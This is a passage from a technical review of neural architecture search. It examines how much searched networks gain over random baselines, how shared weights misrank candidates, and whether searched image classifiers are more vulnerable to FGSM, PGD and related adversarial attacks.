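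An evolutionary search then finds a network for a particular phone. It quickly estimates each candidate's speed from a table of how long each layer takes on that phone, and its accuracy with a predictor that Cai and colleagues fitted to 16,000 networks taken from the supernet. Training the supernet took about 1,200 GPU-hours on V100s, or 50 GPU-days, and finding a network for each additional phone takes very little extra compute.

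Shared weights are less of a problem here than in ENAS because the designer can deploy the network with the same weights that the search used. The score therefore measures the accuracy of the network as deployed, but not how accurate it could become with further training. Training one network for 75 more epochs raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 76.9%. Another network might gain more and overtake it, but the search can't account for this because it ranks networks by their accuracy with inherited weights.

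### Predicting accuracy from a few trained networks

A performance predictor, like the one in the *Progressive* search, learns from a sample of trained networks and estimates the accuracy of the rest. Benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-201 include recorded accuracies, which makes controlled analysis of efficient search methods possible, according to *FENAS* (2026). In a new search space, researchers would first have to train the sample, which adds to the compute the search uses.

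For every network outside that sample, the search uses predicted accuracy instead of measured accuracy. The predictions are therefore least reliable for designs unlike any in the sample, but a search would have to find such designs to improve much on existing networks.

### Scoring networks without training them

Training-free scores, also called zero-cost proxies, reduce computation the most. NASWOT, for example, passes a batch of images through a network with random weights and records which units are active for each image. If two images produce nearly the same pattern, the network will probably have difficulty distinguishing them.

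For example, a network with four units might give two images the patterns 1011 and 1010. These agree in three places, and each pattern agrees with itself in all four, so the 2×2 matrix of these counts has a determinant of 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7. If another network gives the images the patterns 1011 and 0110, they agree in only one place and the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. NASWOT uses the logarithm of the determinant as its score, so the second network, which separates the images better, scores higher.

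Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, put the time to compute such scores at 10 to 700 milliseconds per network, about a hundred-thousandth of the time full training takes. They also report that no single score reliably beats counting a network's weights or arithmetic operations. Some scores do well when candidates differ in size and others when they differ in wiring. Lin and Luo (2025), in *Per-Architecture Training-Free Metric Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, find that individual scores capture only part of an architecture and that their usefulness varies between tasks.

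CoRA-NAS first ranks networks by combining five scores, which takes about 140 milliseconds per network, or 36 minutes for all 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201. It then trains 6.4% of the networks for a few epochs and uses their early progress to correct the ranking of the rest. This second stage takes about 1% of the compute needed for full training.

On NAS-Bench-201, the five scores alone had a rank correlation of 0.927 with true accuracy, and correcting them with brief training raised it to 0.946. This is a small improvement for a stage that takes roughly a thousand times as much computation. The correction was more clearly useful on networks that differ only in width, where it made up for a training-free ranking that was no better than counting weights. With the correction, the correlation was at least 0.715 in all four image search spaces, but it was weak in a space of text networks.

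None of the five scores uses labels, and one is computed on a grid of ones instead of an image. Shuffling all the labels in CIFAR-10 would therefore leave the scores unchanged, even though no network could then learn anything useful from the training set. The scores measure properties that often go with accuracy, but only training a particular network can show whether it is accurate.

*Prediction-powered Neural Architecture Search* (Feuerriegel, 2026) presents PPNAS, a method that combines many training-free scores with a few trained networks. It relies on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small set of true measurements to correct a large set of predictions. For example, if a training-free method predicts an average accuracy of 92% for 10,000 networks, but predicted 93% for 50 trained networks whose true average was 90%, the corrected estimate for the 10,000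 is 92 − 3 = 89%. PPNAS applies this idea to pairs of networks, correcting systematic errors in the training-free predictions of which network is better. Feuerriegel reports state-of-the-art results for searches limited to a few training runs. The correction removes the scores' average error but can't detect when they are wrong about one unusual network.

*Bayesian Optimization in Sequence-to-Architecture Latent Space for Zero-Shot NAS* (2026) maximises a training-free score throughout the entire search and trains only the highest-scoring network. If that network's score is misleading, there is no other trained candidate to compare the network with.

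At this point, further savings in search time matter little. *DIFFNAS* matched the accuracy of DiffusionNAG, a method that needs a trained predictor, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while cutting the search time from about four minutes to 14 seconds. By comparison, training the final DARTS network takes a day and a half.

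## How much of the gain comes from the search

When a searched network sets an accuracy record, the gain could come from the search algorithm, the search space that people designed, the training recipe (such as the number of epochs and the alterations to the training images) or the size of the final model. Published studies usually change several of these at once. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A by hand raised its ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points, while three search methods in nearly the same space ended within 0.2 points of each other.

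Robustness comparisons have the same problem. If a searched network withstands an attack better than a ResNet but also has more weights and a newer training recipe, the result doesn't show that the search made it more robust.

The simplest way researchers isolate the search algorithm's contribution is to draw architectures at random from the same search space, train them with the same recipe, and measure how much less accurate they are than the architectures the algorithm found.

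### Searched networks against random picks

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran four weight-sharing methods ten times each in the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. They trained the cell from each run, along with ten random cells, for 600 epochs. They didn't select among the random cells, so the baseline is an average network.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Best of ten |
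| --- | --- | --- |
| NAO | 96.86% | 97.10% |
| ENAS | 96.76% | 96.95% |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 96.80% |
| Random pick | 96.48% | 96.74% |
| BayesNAS | 95.99% | 96.41% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the searches do about as well as picking cells at random. In their significance tests, however, NAO and ENAS beat the random cells by more than chance would explain, while DARTS did not. Even NAO's lead was only 0.38 percentage points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images.

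When retrained, the published DARTS cell reached 97.15% accuracy, 0.53 points above the average DARTS run in the same study. Its designers had picked it from several runs. The gain from that selection was larger than the 0.14-point gap between an average DARTS run and a randomly picked architecture.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they trained eight searched networks and eight random ones from the same method's space, and computed the relative improvement:

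100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The improvement is relative to the random networks' average accuracy, so if they average 80% and the searched networks average 82%, the improvement is 2.5%. It was negative in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. The results ranged from a 3.4% loss (ENAS on CIFAR-100) to a 2.9% gain (StacNAS, also on CIFAR-100). Only P-DARTS beat the random networks on all five datasets.

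Part of the explanation is that the DARTS space contains hardly any bad networks. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from it on CIFAR-10. The mean accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst network reached 96.18%. DARTS's published 97.24% is about 0.9 standard deviations above that mean. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, roughly one random network in five or six does at least as well.

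They then replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set that included plain 7×7 and 11×11 convolutions. Random networks from this worse space were only 0.18 points less accurate. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the hand-designed structure around the operations, which every network in the space shares, whether or not a search found it.

### Random search with early stopping

Unlike a random pick, random search tries many networks and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested it with about the same computing budget as DARTS and two ways to save computation.

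Random search with early stopping trains each random network for one epoch, trains the best quarter up to four epochs, and keeps repeating this with a quarter of the networks and four times the epochs, up to a limit of 300 epochs. In a simplified version with 64 networks, 16 continue to 4 epochs, 4 to 16 epochs and 1 to 64. That takes 64 + 48 + 48 + 48 = 208 epochs, whereas training all 64 networks for 64 epochs would take 4,096. Nine GPU-days were enough to try over 700 networks.

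The other was ENAS without the controller. They trained a supernet on randomly chosen candidates, used the shared weights to score thousands more, and kept the best.

| Method | Mean test error on CIFAR-10 | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search, as reported in *DARTS* | 3.29% | 3.2M |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.2M |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 4.3M |
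| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 3.3M |

DARTS had looked half a point better than random search, but most of that lead disappeared once random search had a comparable budget. Some of the lead probably remains, because random search's 2.85% is the best of six independent runs, which averaged 2.92%, and Li and Talwalkar had tuned its settings first. The networks also differ in size, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the search algorithm.

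They also examined 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at major conferences since 2018. None supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly, such as the code for both phases and the random seeds.

### Larger spaces, where random search falls behind

These tests used small images and a search space in which almost every network performs well. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, the Google team behind TuNAS repeated the comparison on ImageNet, in three larger spaces of networks small enough to run on phones. For the baseline, the team drew random networks within 1 ms of the target latency and trained each for 90 epochs. They then retrained the one with the best validation accuracy for 360 epochs.

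| Search space | Possible networks | Best of 50 random networks | TuNAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| Based on MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 73.5% | 75.2% |

TuNAS beat random search by one to two points, even though random search used two to three times as much computation. Each figure is an average over five complete repetitions, so a lucky run can't explain the difference.

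The first two rows also show that people's design choices and algorithmic search can replace each other. In the original ProxylessNAS space, the designers fixed the number of filters in each layer at values close to those from the earlier MnasNet search. In the enlarged space, the search sets these numbers. That change made random search 0.8 points worse and TuNAS only 0.3 points better, so the gap between them widened mostly because random search lost the benefit of good preset values.

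TuNAS thus recovered good filter counts without being given them, so the algorithm made a real contribution. But it did not go far beyond what was already known. In the third space it practically tied with MobileNetV3, which reached 75.3% in the same training setup.

### Benchmarks that list every network

Nobody can say how far a search result is from the best network in a space of 10²¹ networks. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) measured this distance in a much smaller space by training every network in it. The cells in that space have at most seven nodes and nine connections, according to *FreeREA* (2022), and use three operations: 1×1 convolution, 3×3 convolution and 3×3 max pooling.

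That gives 423,624 distinct networks. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), each network was trained on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs, which produced over five million trained models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computation at 120 TPU-years. A new search algorithm can look up a candidate network's accuracy in a table instead of training the network.

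Dong and colleagues point out that some search methods can't run directly on NAS-Bench-101. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) uses a simpler space that suits almost any method, including those with a supernet. Its cell has four nodes and six connections, and each connection carries one of five options: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent because skip connections and missing connections can make two different descriptions produce the same network. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023), which measures robustness across this space, reports 6,466 distinct cells. The benchmark has results for each cell after 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken ImageNet with 120 classes.

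Yu and colleagues ran three weight-sharing methods ten times each on NAS-Bench-101. They then repeated two of them with the recorded accuracies in place of scores from shared weights:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Best of ten runs | Rank of that network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENAS, shared weights | 91.83% | 92.54% | 96,939 |
| DARTS, shared weights | 92.21% | 93.02% | 57,079 |
| NAO, shared weights | 92.59% | 93.33% | 19,552 |
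| ENAS, recorded accuracies | 93.54% | 94.04% | 4,610 |
| NAO, recorded accuracies | 93.08% | 94.11% | 3,543 |
| Best network in the space | | 95.06% | 1 |

About 23% of all networks are at least as good as the best one ENAS found in ten searches with shared weights. The chance that ten random picks would all miss that 23% is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, so the random picks have a 93% chance of matching or beating ENAS. When ENAS uses the recorded accuracies instead of shared weights, it has a 90% chance of beating ten random picks.

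The controller in ENAS can therefore find good networks if its scores are accurate. Even then, its best result was a full point below the best network in the search space, though that network's score is probably slightly inflated by luck, since it is the highest of 423,624 measurements. Results on NAS-Bench-201 are similar for methods that train each candidate separately. On CIFAR-100, aging evolution scored 0.8 points higher than random search but 1.7 points lower than the best cell.

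### How shared weights misrank candidates

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every possible pair of candidates. *SGAS* (2019) gives the formula for n candidates:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Here are five invented networks:

| Network | Accuracy after separate training | Score with shared weights |
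| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 94.2% | 71% |
| B | 93.9% | 70% |
| C | 93.1% | 74% |
| D | 92.0% | 66% |
| E | 90.5% | 58% |

The shared weights order eight of the ten pairs correctly and reverse A–C and B–C, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Despite this fairly high τ, the search picks C, which is actually third. Most of the agreement comes from pairs that include D or E, which the search would not have picked anyway.

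In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a space of only 64 networks. They trained each network separately ten times to establish the true order, then ranked all 64 with shared weights. Depending on what they varied between runs, the average tau was 0.46 to 0.51, and the network ranked first with shared weights was on average 16th to 19th in the true order. The shared-weight rankings were reliable for picking out poor networks but of little use for telling the good ones apart.

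The ranking also depends on when the search stops. In one run, the rank correlation (τ) varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports a larger test with 10,000 candidates. After 150 epochs of supernet training, another tenth of an epoch reversed the order of about 23% of all pairs of candidates (τ = 0.547 between the rankings before and after).

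Zhang and colleagues trace much of this instability to interference between candidates that share weights. Near the end of the search, training a candidate on a single batch was enough to make it score highest of all. When they gave each candidate its own copy of the finished supernet's weights and trained it alone for about five batches, tau rose to nearly 0.8, as high as that of a ranking based on one full training run per network.

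More sharing seems to make the ranking worse. On NAS-Bench-101, Yu and colleagues measured an average tau of 0.441 for cells with three nodes and 0.195 for cells with seven. A tau of 0.195 means that ranking with shared weights puts 40% of pairs in the wrong order.

Shared weights still carry some information, but whether it helps depends on the search space. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that searches guided by shared weights sometimes but not consistently beat random search. In one search space, a guided search had a 61% chance of beating random search in the same amount of time.

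### Why DARTS drifts towards skip connections

DARTS has another ranking problem because it scores operations inside a mixture. A skip connection has no weights, so it passes on useful information from the first step, while a convolution starts with random weights and outputs something close to noise. So early in the search, giving the skip connection a larger share of the mixture lowers the validation loss.

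The skip connection's larger share then slows the convolution's training, because the gradient that reaches each operation in the mixture is multiplied by that operation's share. If the two operations start at 50% each and the skip connection rises to 80%, the convolution falls to 20%. Its gradient becomes 2.5 times smaller, so it takes longer to become useful.

Skip connections also make deep networks easier to train, as the ResNet experiments showed, so part of a skip connection's score in the supernet reflects how much it helps train the convolutions next to it. That benefit is lost if the final cell keeps only the skip connection and drops those convolutions.

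In an extreme case on NAS-Bench-201, DARTS reached 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best cell reaches 94.37%, according to results that Subbotko (2026) compiled in *MIDAS*. Accuracy did not vary between runs because every run ended with the same cell, made entirely of skip connections. Such a cell has no weights, so only the layers between the cells, which the search does not change, can learn.

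Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- P-DARTS, from *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), deepens the supernet in stages while removing weak operations. In the version that Yang and colleagues ran, it grows from 5 to 11 to 17 cells, while the number of operations falls from eight to five to three. It randomly switches off skip connections during the search, more often at each stage, and allows at most two in the final cell.
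- DARTS-PT ignores the scores at the end. It removes operations one at a time and keeps those whose removal costs the most accuracy.
- DARTS− (pronounced "DARTS minus") adds a separate skip connection beside each mixture and gradually fades it out. This connection supports the training, so the skip connection inside the mixture gets less credit for doing so.
- MIDAS, the 2026 method, replaces the fixed scores with ones that a small attention module computes from each image, patch by patch. It scores pairs of inputs together, because the final cell keeps two inputs per node. After the search, it averages the scores over many training images to choose a single architecture.

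These changes make a large difference on NAS-Bench-201. DARTS− averaged 93.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and MIDAS averaged 94.21%, with 94.36% in its best run. MIDAS was less reliable when Subbotko ran the search on CIFAR-100, where it averaged 70.6%, compared with 73.5% for the best cell in the benchmark.

In the original DARTS space, the repairs matter far less. MIDAS reached 97.42% accuracy, DARTS 97.24% and the average random network 97.03%. P-DARTS also limits cells to two skip connections, a rule people added after seeing the search fail, so its results partly reflect human judgement about what makes a good cell.

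### What the training recipe contributes

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the training recipe by training eight random cells from the DARTS space with ten different recipes. The simplest was plain training for 600 epochs. The most elaborate added cutout, automatically chosen image alterations, random removal of paths during training and an extra classifier partway through the network. It also trained for 1,500 epochs and used wider layers, so a little of its effect comes from the larger model.

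Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than three points between the two recipes, while the largest gain from any search method on that dataset in the study was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random cells reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. The recipes had a similar effect on a ResNet-50.

Searched networks are mostly newer than the hand-designed networks they are compared with and were trained with newer recipes, which affects historical comparisons. The TuNAS team retrained several phone networks with identical settings. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, which was designed by hand, rose from the published 72.0% to 73.3%, while the searched MnasNet-B1 stayed at 74.5%. This reduced the searched network's lead from 2.5 points to 1.2.

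ResNet-50 has gained even more from retraining. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, raised its ImageNet accuracy from the usual 76% or so to 80.4% with a longer and more elaborate training recipe, without changing the architecture or adding data. EfficientNet-B4, which needs about the same number of multiply-adds, reached 82.9% in the 2019 figures, 6.9 points above ResNet-50. That is 2.5 points above the retrained ResNet-50, though a newer recipe might improve B4 as well.

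Architecture still matters after the training recipe is modernised. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), who introduced ConvNeXt in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, first retrained ResNet-50 with a recipe borrowed from vision transformers, which raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the design one step at a time, by hand rather than with a search algorithm, and gained about 3.2 more points, reaching about 82% with a similar amount of computation.

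RegNet comes from a method halfway between search and hand design. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of random networks from a broad space, studied what the good ones had in common, and narrowed the space by hand. They settled on a simple rule that layers get steadily wider with depth, and chose the final networks by random search among those that follow it. When trained the same way and with similar computation, the medium and large RegNets were more accurate than EfficientNets and up to five times as fast on a GPU, though EfficientNets were still ahead among the smallest networks.

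## Adversarial attacks on searched and hand-designed networks

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Epsilon (ε) is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital images usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write epsilon as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a change people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and epsilon.

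Two studies attacked both searched and hand-designed networks, and each concluded that the searched ones are generally easier to fool. That conclusion depends a good deal on the attacks and networks they chose.

### FGSM and PGD

Unlike training, a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

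Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so at ε = 8/255 a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 whether its gradient is 0.2 or 0.0003, and 92 if its gradient is negative.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If changing each value shifts the network's scores by 0.001 in the harmful direction, and the effects add up, the total shift is about 3.

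Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The clip function performs the projection by moving any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value of 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down. Many versions start from a random point near the original image and repeat the attack from several such points.

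Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label. Computing the gradient in either formula requires the network's weights, so both describe white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.

### Why a weak attack makes a network look robust

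Robust accuracy measured by attacking a network can be too high but not too low. Each successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists for that image, but a better attack might succeed on images where the first one failed.

FGSM can fail by stepping too far. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value, and d is the change in units of 1/255. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so the network is wrong when the margin is negative. If the margin is (d − 4)² − 3, it is 13 before the attack. With ε = 8/255, FGSM moves to d = 8 in one step, where the margin is 13 again. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches d = 2, where the margin is 1, and then d = 4, where it is −3 and the network is wrong.

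Extreme confidence can also make a gradient-based attack fail. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the loss is nearly flat, and the computer may round its gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction in which to change the image, although a change that would cause a misclassification may exist.

Jung and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters on the 6,466 distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201. The figures below are for cells that aging evolution picked for clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 searches. Epsilon is 1/255, the smallest possible change to a stored pixel value.

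| Attack | Method | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 94.5% |
| Square | random search over 5,000 iterations, no gradients | 68.9% |
| FGSM | one gradient step | 63.3% |
| PGD | 40 gradient steps | 40.2% |
| APGD | 100 gradient steps with a shrinking step size | 18.1% |

APGD shows that these networks withstand the smallest possible change on at most 18% of images, while FGSM alone would suggest nearly two thirds. The ranking of architectures also changes with the attack. Jung and colleagues found that rankings from the same attack at different epsilons agree better than rankings from different attacks.

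AutoAttack, now a standard test, combines four attacks for this reason. Two are versions of APGD, which adjusts its own step size, so a researcher can't accidentally weaken it by choosing a poor one. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square, is usually weaker but still works when a network's gradients are misleading. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, if no single attack succeeds on more than 60 of 100 images, but 70 images are misclassified under at least one attack, robust accuracy is 30%.

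### Published networks on CIFAR-10

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared well-known searched and hand-designed networks. None had undergone adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. The attacks used ε = 8/255, and PGD took ten steps of size 2/255.

| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
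| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | hand-designed | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | hand-designed | 94.4% | 50.1% | 23.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | hand-designed | 94.8% | 50.9% | 24.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | hand-designed | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| VGG-16 | hand-designed | 94.1% | 52.4% | 20.0% |
| DARTS | searched | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |
| P-DARTS | searched | 97.1% | 58.7% | 9.3% |
| PC-DARTS | searched | 97.1% | 60.6% | 9.8% |
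| NSGA-Net | searched | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| ProxylessNAS | searched | 97.9% | 51.7% | 3.2% |

Four of the five searched networks did better than every hand-designed one under FGSM, but all five did worse than every hand-designed one under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. Under PGD, the weakest hand-designed network (VGG-16) kept almost twice as much accuracy as the best searched network (NSGA-Net). DARTS's accuracy was 51 percentage points lower under PGD than under FGSM, so it classified at least half of the test images correctly under FGSM but not under PGD.

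The gap under PGD is far too large to be explained by the random choice of test images, but it could come from differences in training. Devaguptapu and colleagues downloaded the networks or trained them to match the original papers, so the training recipes differed, and the searched networks had two to four points more clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues later trained a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs and reached 96.6% and 96.7% accuracy, so the hand-designed networks in the table could have improved without any change in architecture.

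The CIFAR-100 results suggest that clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. DenseNet-169 and DARTS both had 82.4% clean accuracy, but under PGD accuracy fell to 7.4% for DenseNet-169 and 2.3% for DARTS. Their training recipes could still have differed in ways that affect robustness but not clean accuracy. The comparison also includes only one trained network per published architecture, and accuracy under PGD varied widely among random cells from the DARTS search space, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

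Even the best network in the table misclassified about three quarters of the images under PGD, so none of the networks would be safe to use without a defence where someone has a reason to attack.

### Does the result hold for larger and harder datasets?

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that as the dataset grows or the task becomes harder, hand-designed networks become more robust than searched ones under every attack, not only PGD. Their ImageNet figures only partly support this. These figures are top-5 accuracies, so an attack succeeds only if it pushes the correct label out of the network's five best guesses, and the percentages can't be compared with those for CIFAR-10.

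| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy (top-5) | Under PGD | Under AutoPGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | hand-designed | 91.5% | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18 | hand-designed | 89.1% | 2.4% | 21.7% |
| DARTS | searched | 91.3% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-50 | hand-designed | 92.9% | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| PC-DARTS | searched | 92.5% | 4.8% | 21.4% |
| ProxylessNAS | searched | 92.5% | 6.5% | 22.3% |
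| DenseNet-121 | hand-designed | 92.0% | 6.9% | 24.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | searched | 91.4% | 8.1% | 25.6% |
| DenseNet-169 | hand-designed | 92.8% | 10.5% | 27.2% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | searched, then scaled by rule | 92.7% | 17.0% | 29.6% |

ProxylessNAS, the weakest network on CIFAR-10, beat both ResNets here, and hand-designed networks had the two lowest scores. Without EfficientNet, the five hand-designed networks averaged 5.2% under PGD and the six searched ones averaged 4.3%. Under FGSM, all six searched networks beat both ResNets and VGG-16.

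The paper bases its conclusion on a comparison of the best network of each kind, and on ImageNet the best hand-designed one is DenseNet-169. It discusses EfficientNet separately, as a mixture of search and hand-made scaling. If EfficientNet counts as searched, the result reverses. All eight EfficientNet versions kept more accuracy than ResNet-50 under PGD, and five kept more than DenseNet-169.

Within the EfficientNet family, robust accuracy peaked at B4 and fell to between 9% and 12% for B5, B6 and B7. Devaguptapu and colleagues infer from this that adding weights stops helping beyond roughly 20 to 25 million. But they used 224 × 224 pixel images for every version, whereas Tan and Le designed the larger versions for larger images. B7's top-5 accuracy on unaltered images was only 91.6%, barely above B0's, so the mismatch in image size may explain the decline.

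The third test used photographs of 102 kinds of flowers. VGG-16 came first with 27.6% under PGD, although it had come last on ImageNet. DARTS was second with 19.3%, ahead of both DenseNets and both ResNets, while the other searched networks were below 10%. The rankings vary so much between datasets that five or so networks of each kind are too few to establish a trend with dataset size.

### Two odd results in the same study

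AutoPGD is another name for APGD, so networks should be no more accurate under it than under ordinary PGD. Accuracy was slightly lower under AutoPGD on the flower photographs and, for the DARTS-type networks, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, ResNet-18 kept 21.7% accuracy under AutoPGD and only 2.4% under PGD, and the other networks showed the same pattern.

The paper doesn't explain this, but top-5 scoring is probably the cause. AutoPGD's standard code is designed to make the network's top prediction wrong, so it skips any image whose top prediction is already wrong. Top-5 scoring still counts such an image as correct if the true label ranks second to fifth.

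ResNet-18 usually gets about 70% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and its top-5 accuracy here was 89%. About 19% of the images, those with the correct label in the top five but not first, would therefore count as correct without being attacked. Subtracting them from the 21.7% accuracy under AutoPGD leaves between 2% and 3%, close to the PGD figure. For DenseNet-169, which usually gets about 76% top-1 accuracy, the same subtraction leaves about 10%, compared with 10.5% under PGD. If this is right, most of the accuracy in the AutoPGD column comes from images that were never attacked, and the column measures robustness poorly.

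The black-box test on CIFAR-10 is also hard to believe. Devaguptapu and colleagues made adversarial examples against each of four source networks and tried them on all ten networks. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 14% on every network, and the choice of source made almost no difference. ResNet-18 scored 9.6%, compared with 24.3% when PGD attacked it directly. Adversarial examples made against another network normally work less well than those made against the target itself, and random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. A much larger epsilon or a mistake in preparing the images could produce such figures, so they are weak evidence about how attacks transfer between networks.

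### The same training for every network

Pang and colleagues used the same training recipe to compare seven hand-designed networks, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and WideResNet, with networks from ten NAS methods, including NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS. One of the ten methods was random sampling from the search space. They trained all 17 networks for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on a 60-class subset of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

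This brought the two groups closer together in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the searched networks ranged from 96.7% to 97.2%, and all the hand-designed ones except VGG ranged from 96.5% to 96.8%. The gap remained larger on the shrunken ImageNet, where searched networks reached 72–77% and hand-designed ones 62–74%. All the networks were trained with the same recipe, but it is essentially the one from the DARTS paper and may suit the searched networks better.

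Pang and colleagues' main attack was targeted PGD on 1,000 test images, with ε = 8/255. They used an easy target, the label the network ranked second, and a hard one, the label it ranked last. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against searched networks more than 90% of the time with the easy target and more than 75% with the hard one. For DARTS, the rates were 100% and 86.7%. Success rates were generally lower for the hand-designed networks on all three datasets.

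A black-box attack called NES gave a similar result on CIFAR-10, most clearly with the hard target. NES estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It makes two copies of the image, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and compares their outputs to see which direction helps the attack. It then averages over many such pairs, using 400 queries in this test, to approximate the gradient.

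Pang and colleagues also varied epsilon in an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10. The hand-designed networks resisted the attack better at every value, but their lead shrank as epsilon grew because the attack's success rate approached 100% for both groups. A hand-designed architecture might therefore help against an attacker who can make only very small changes, but it offers little protection against larger ones.

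These PGD attacks were short, with three steps for the easy target, seven for the hard one, and five random restarts. Three steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, which is less than epsilon allows. The attack's successes still prove that the searched networks are vulnerable, but the hand-designed networks might not resist a longer attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that searched networks give an attacker more useful gradients. If so, extra steps might help more against the hand-designed networks and narrow the gap.

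On CIFAR-10, Devaguptapu and colleagues used more attack steps than Pang and colleagues, but only Pang and colleagues used the same training recipe for every network. Both studies found the searched networks easier to fool, so the result is reasonably convincing for networks built from repeated cells and tested on small images. Pang and colleagues did not test block-based networks such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, and EfficientNet was the most robust family in the ImageNet comparison.

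### Shared weaknesses

Pang and colleagues also counted how many networks failed on the same images. They attacked each network separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 4/255 and the hard target. The attack succeeded against seven searched networks on over 300 images, but against seven hand-designed networks on fewer than ten.

The unequal numbers of networks exaggerate this contrast, because an image had to fool all seven hand-designed networks to reach seven, but only seven of the ten searched ones. If each attack had an independent 60% chance of success against each network, about 28 of the 1,000 images would fool all seven hand-designed networks (0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028), while about 215 would fool exactly seven of the ten searched ones. The searched networks also had higher individual failure rates, which raises the overlap further. A fairer test would use equal numbers of networks and compare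 the overlap with that expected by chance.

The groups also differ in variety. The searched networks came from similar search spaces and stacked cells with many of the same operations, whereas Pang and colleagues chose the hand-designed ones for their diverse designs. Attack success rates were more tightly clustered for the searched networks. This similarity could come from the common search space rather than the search itself, since seven variants of ResNet might share their weaknesses just as much.

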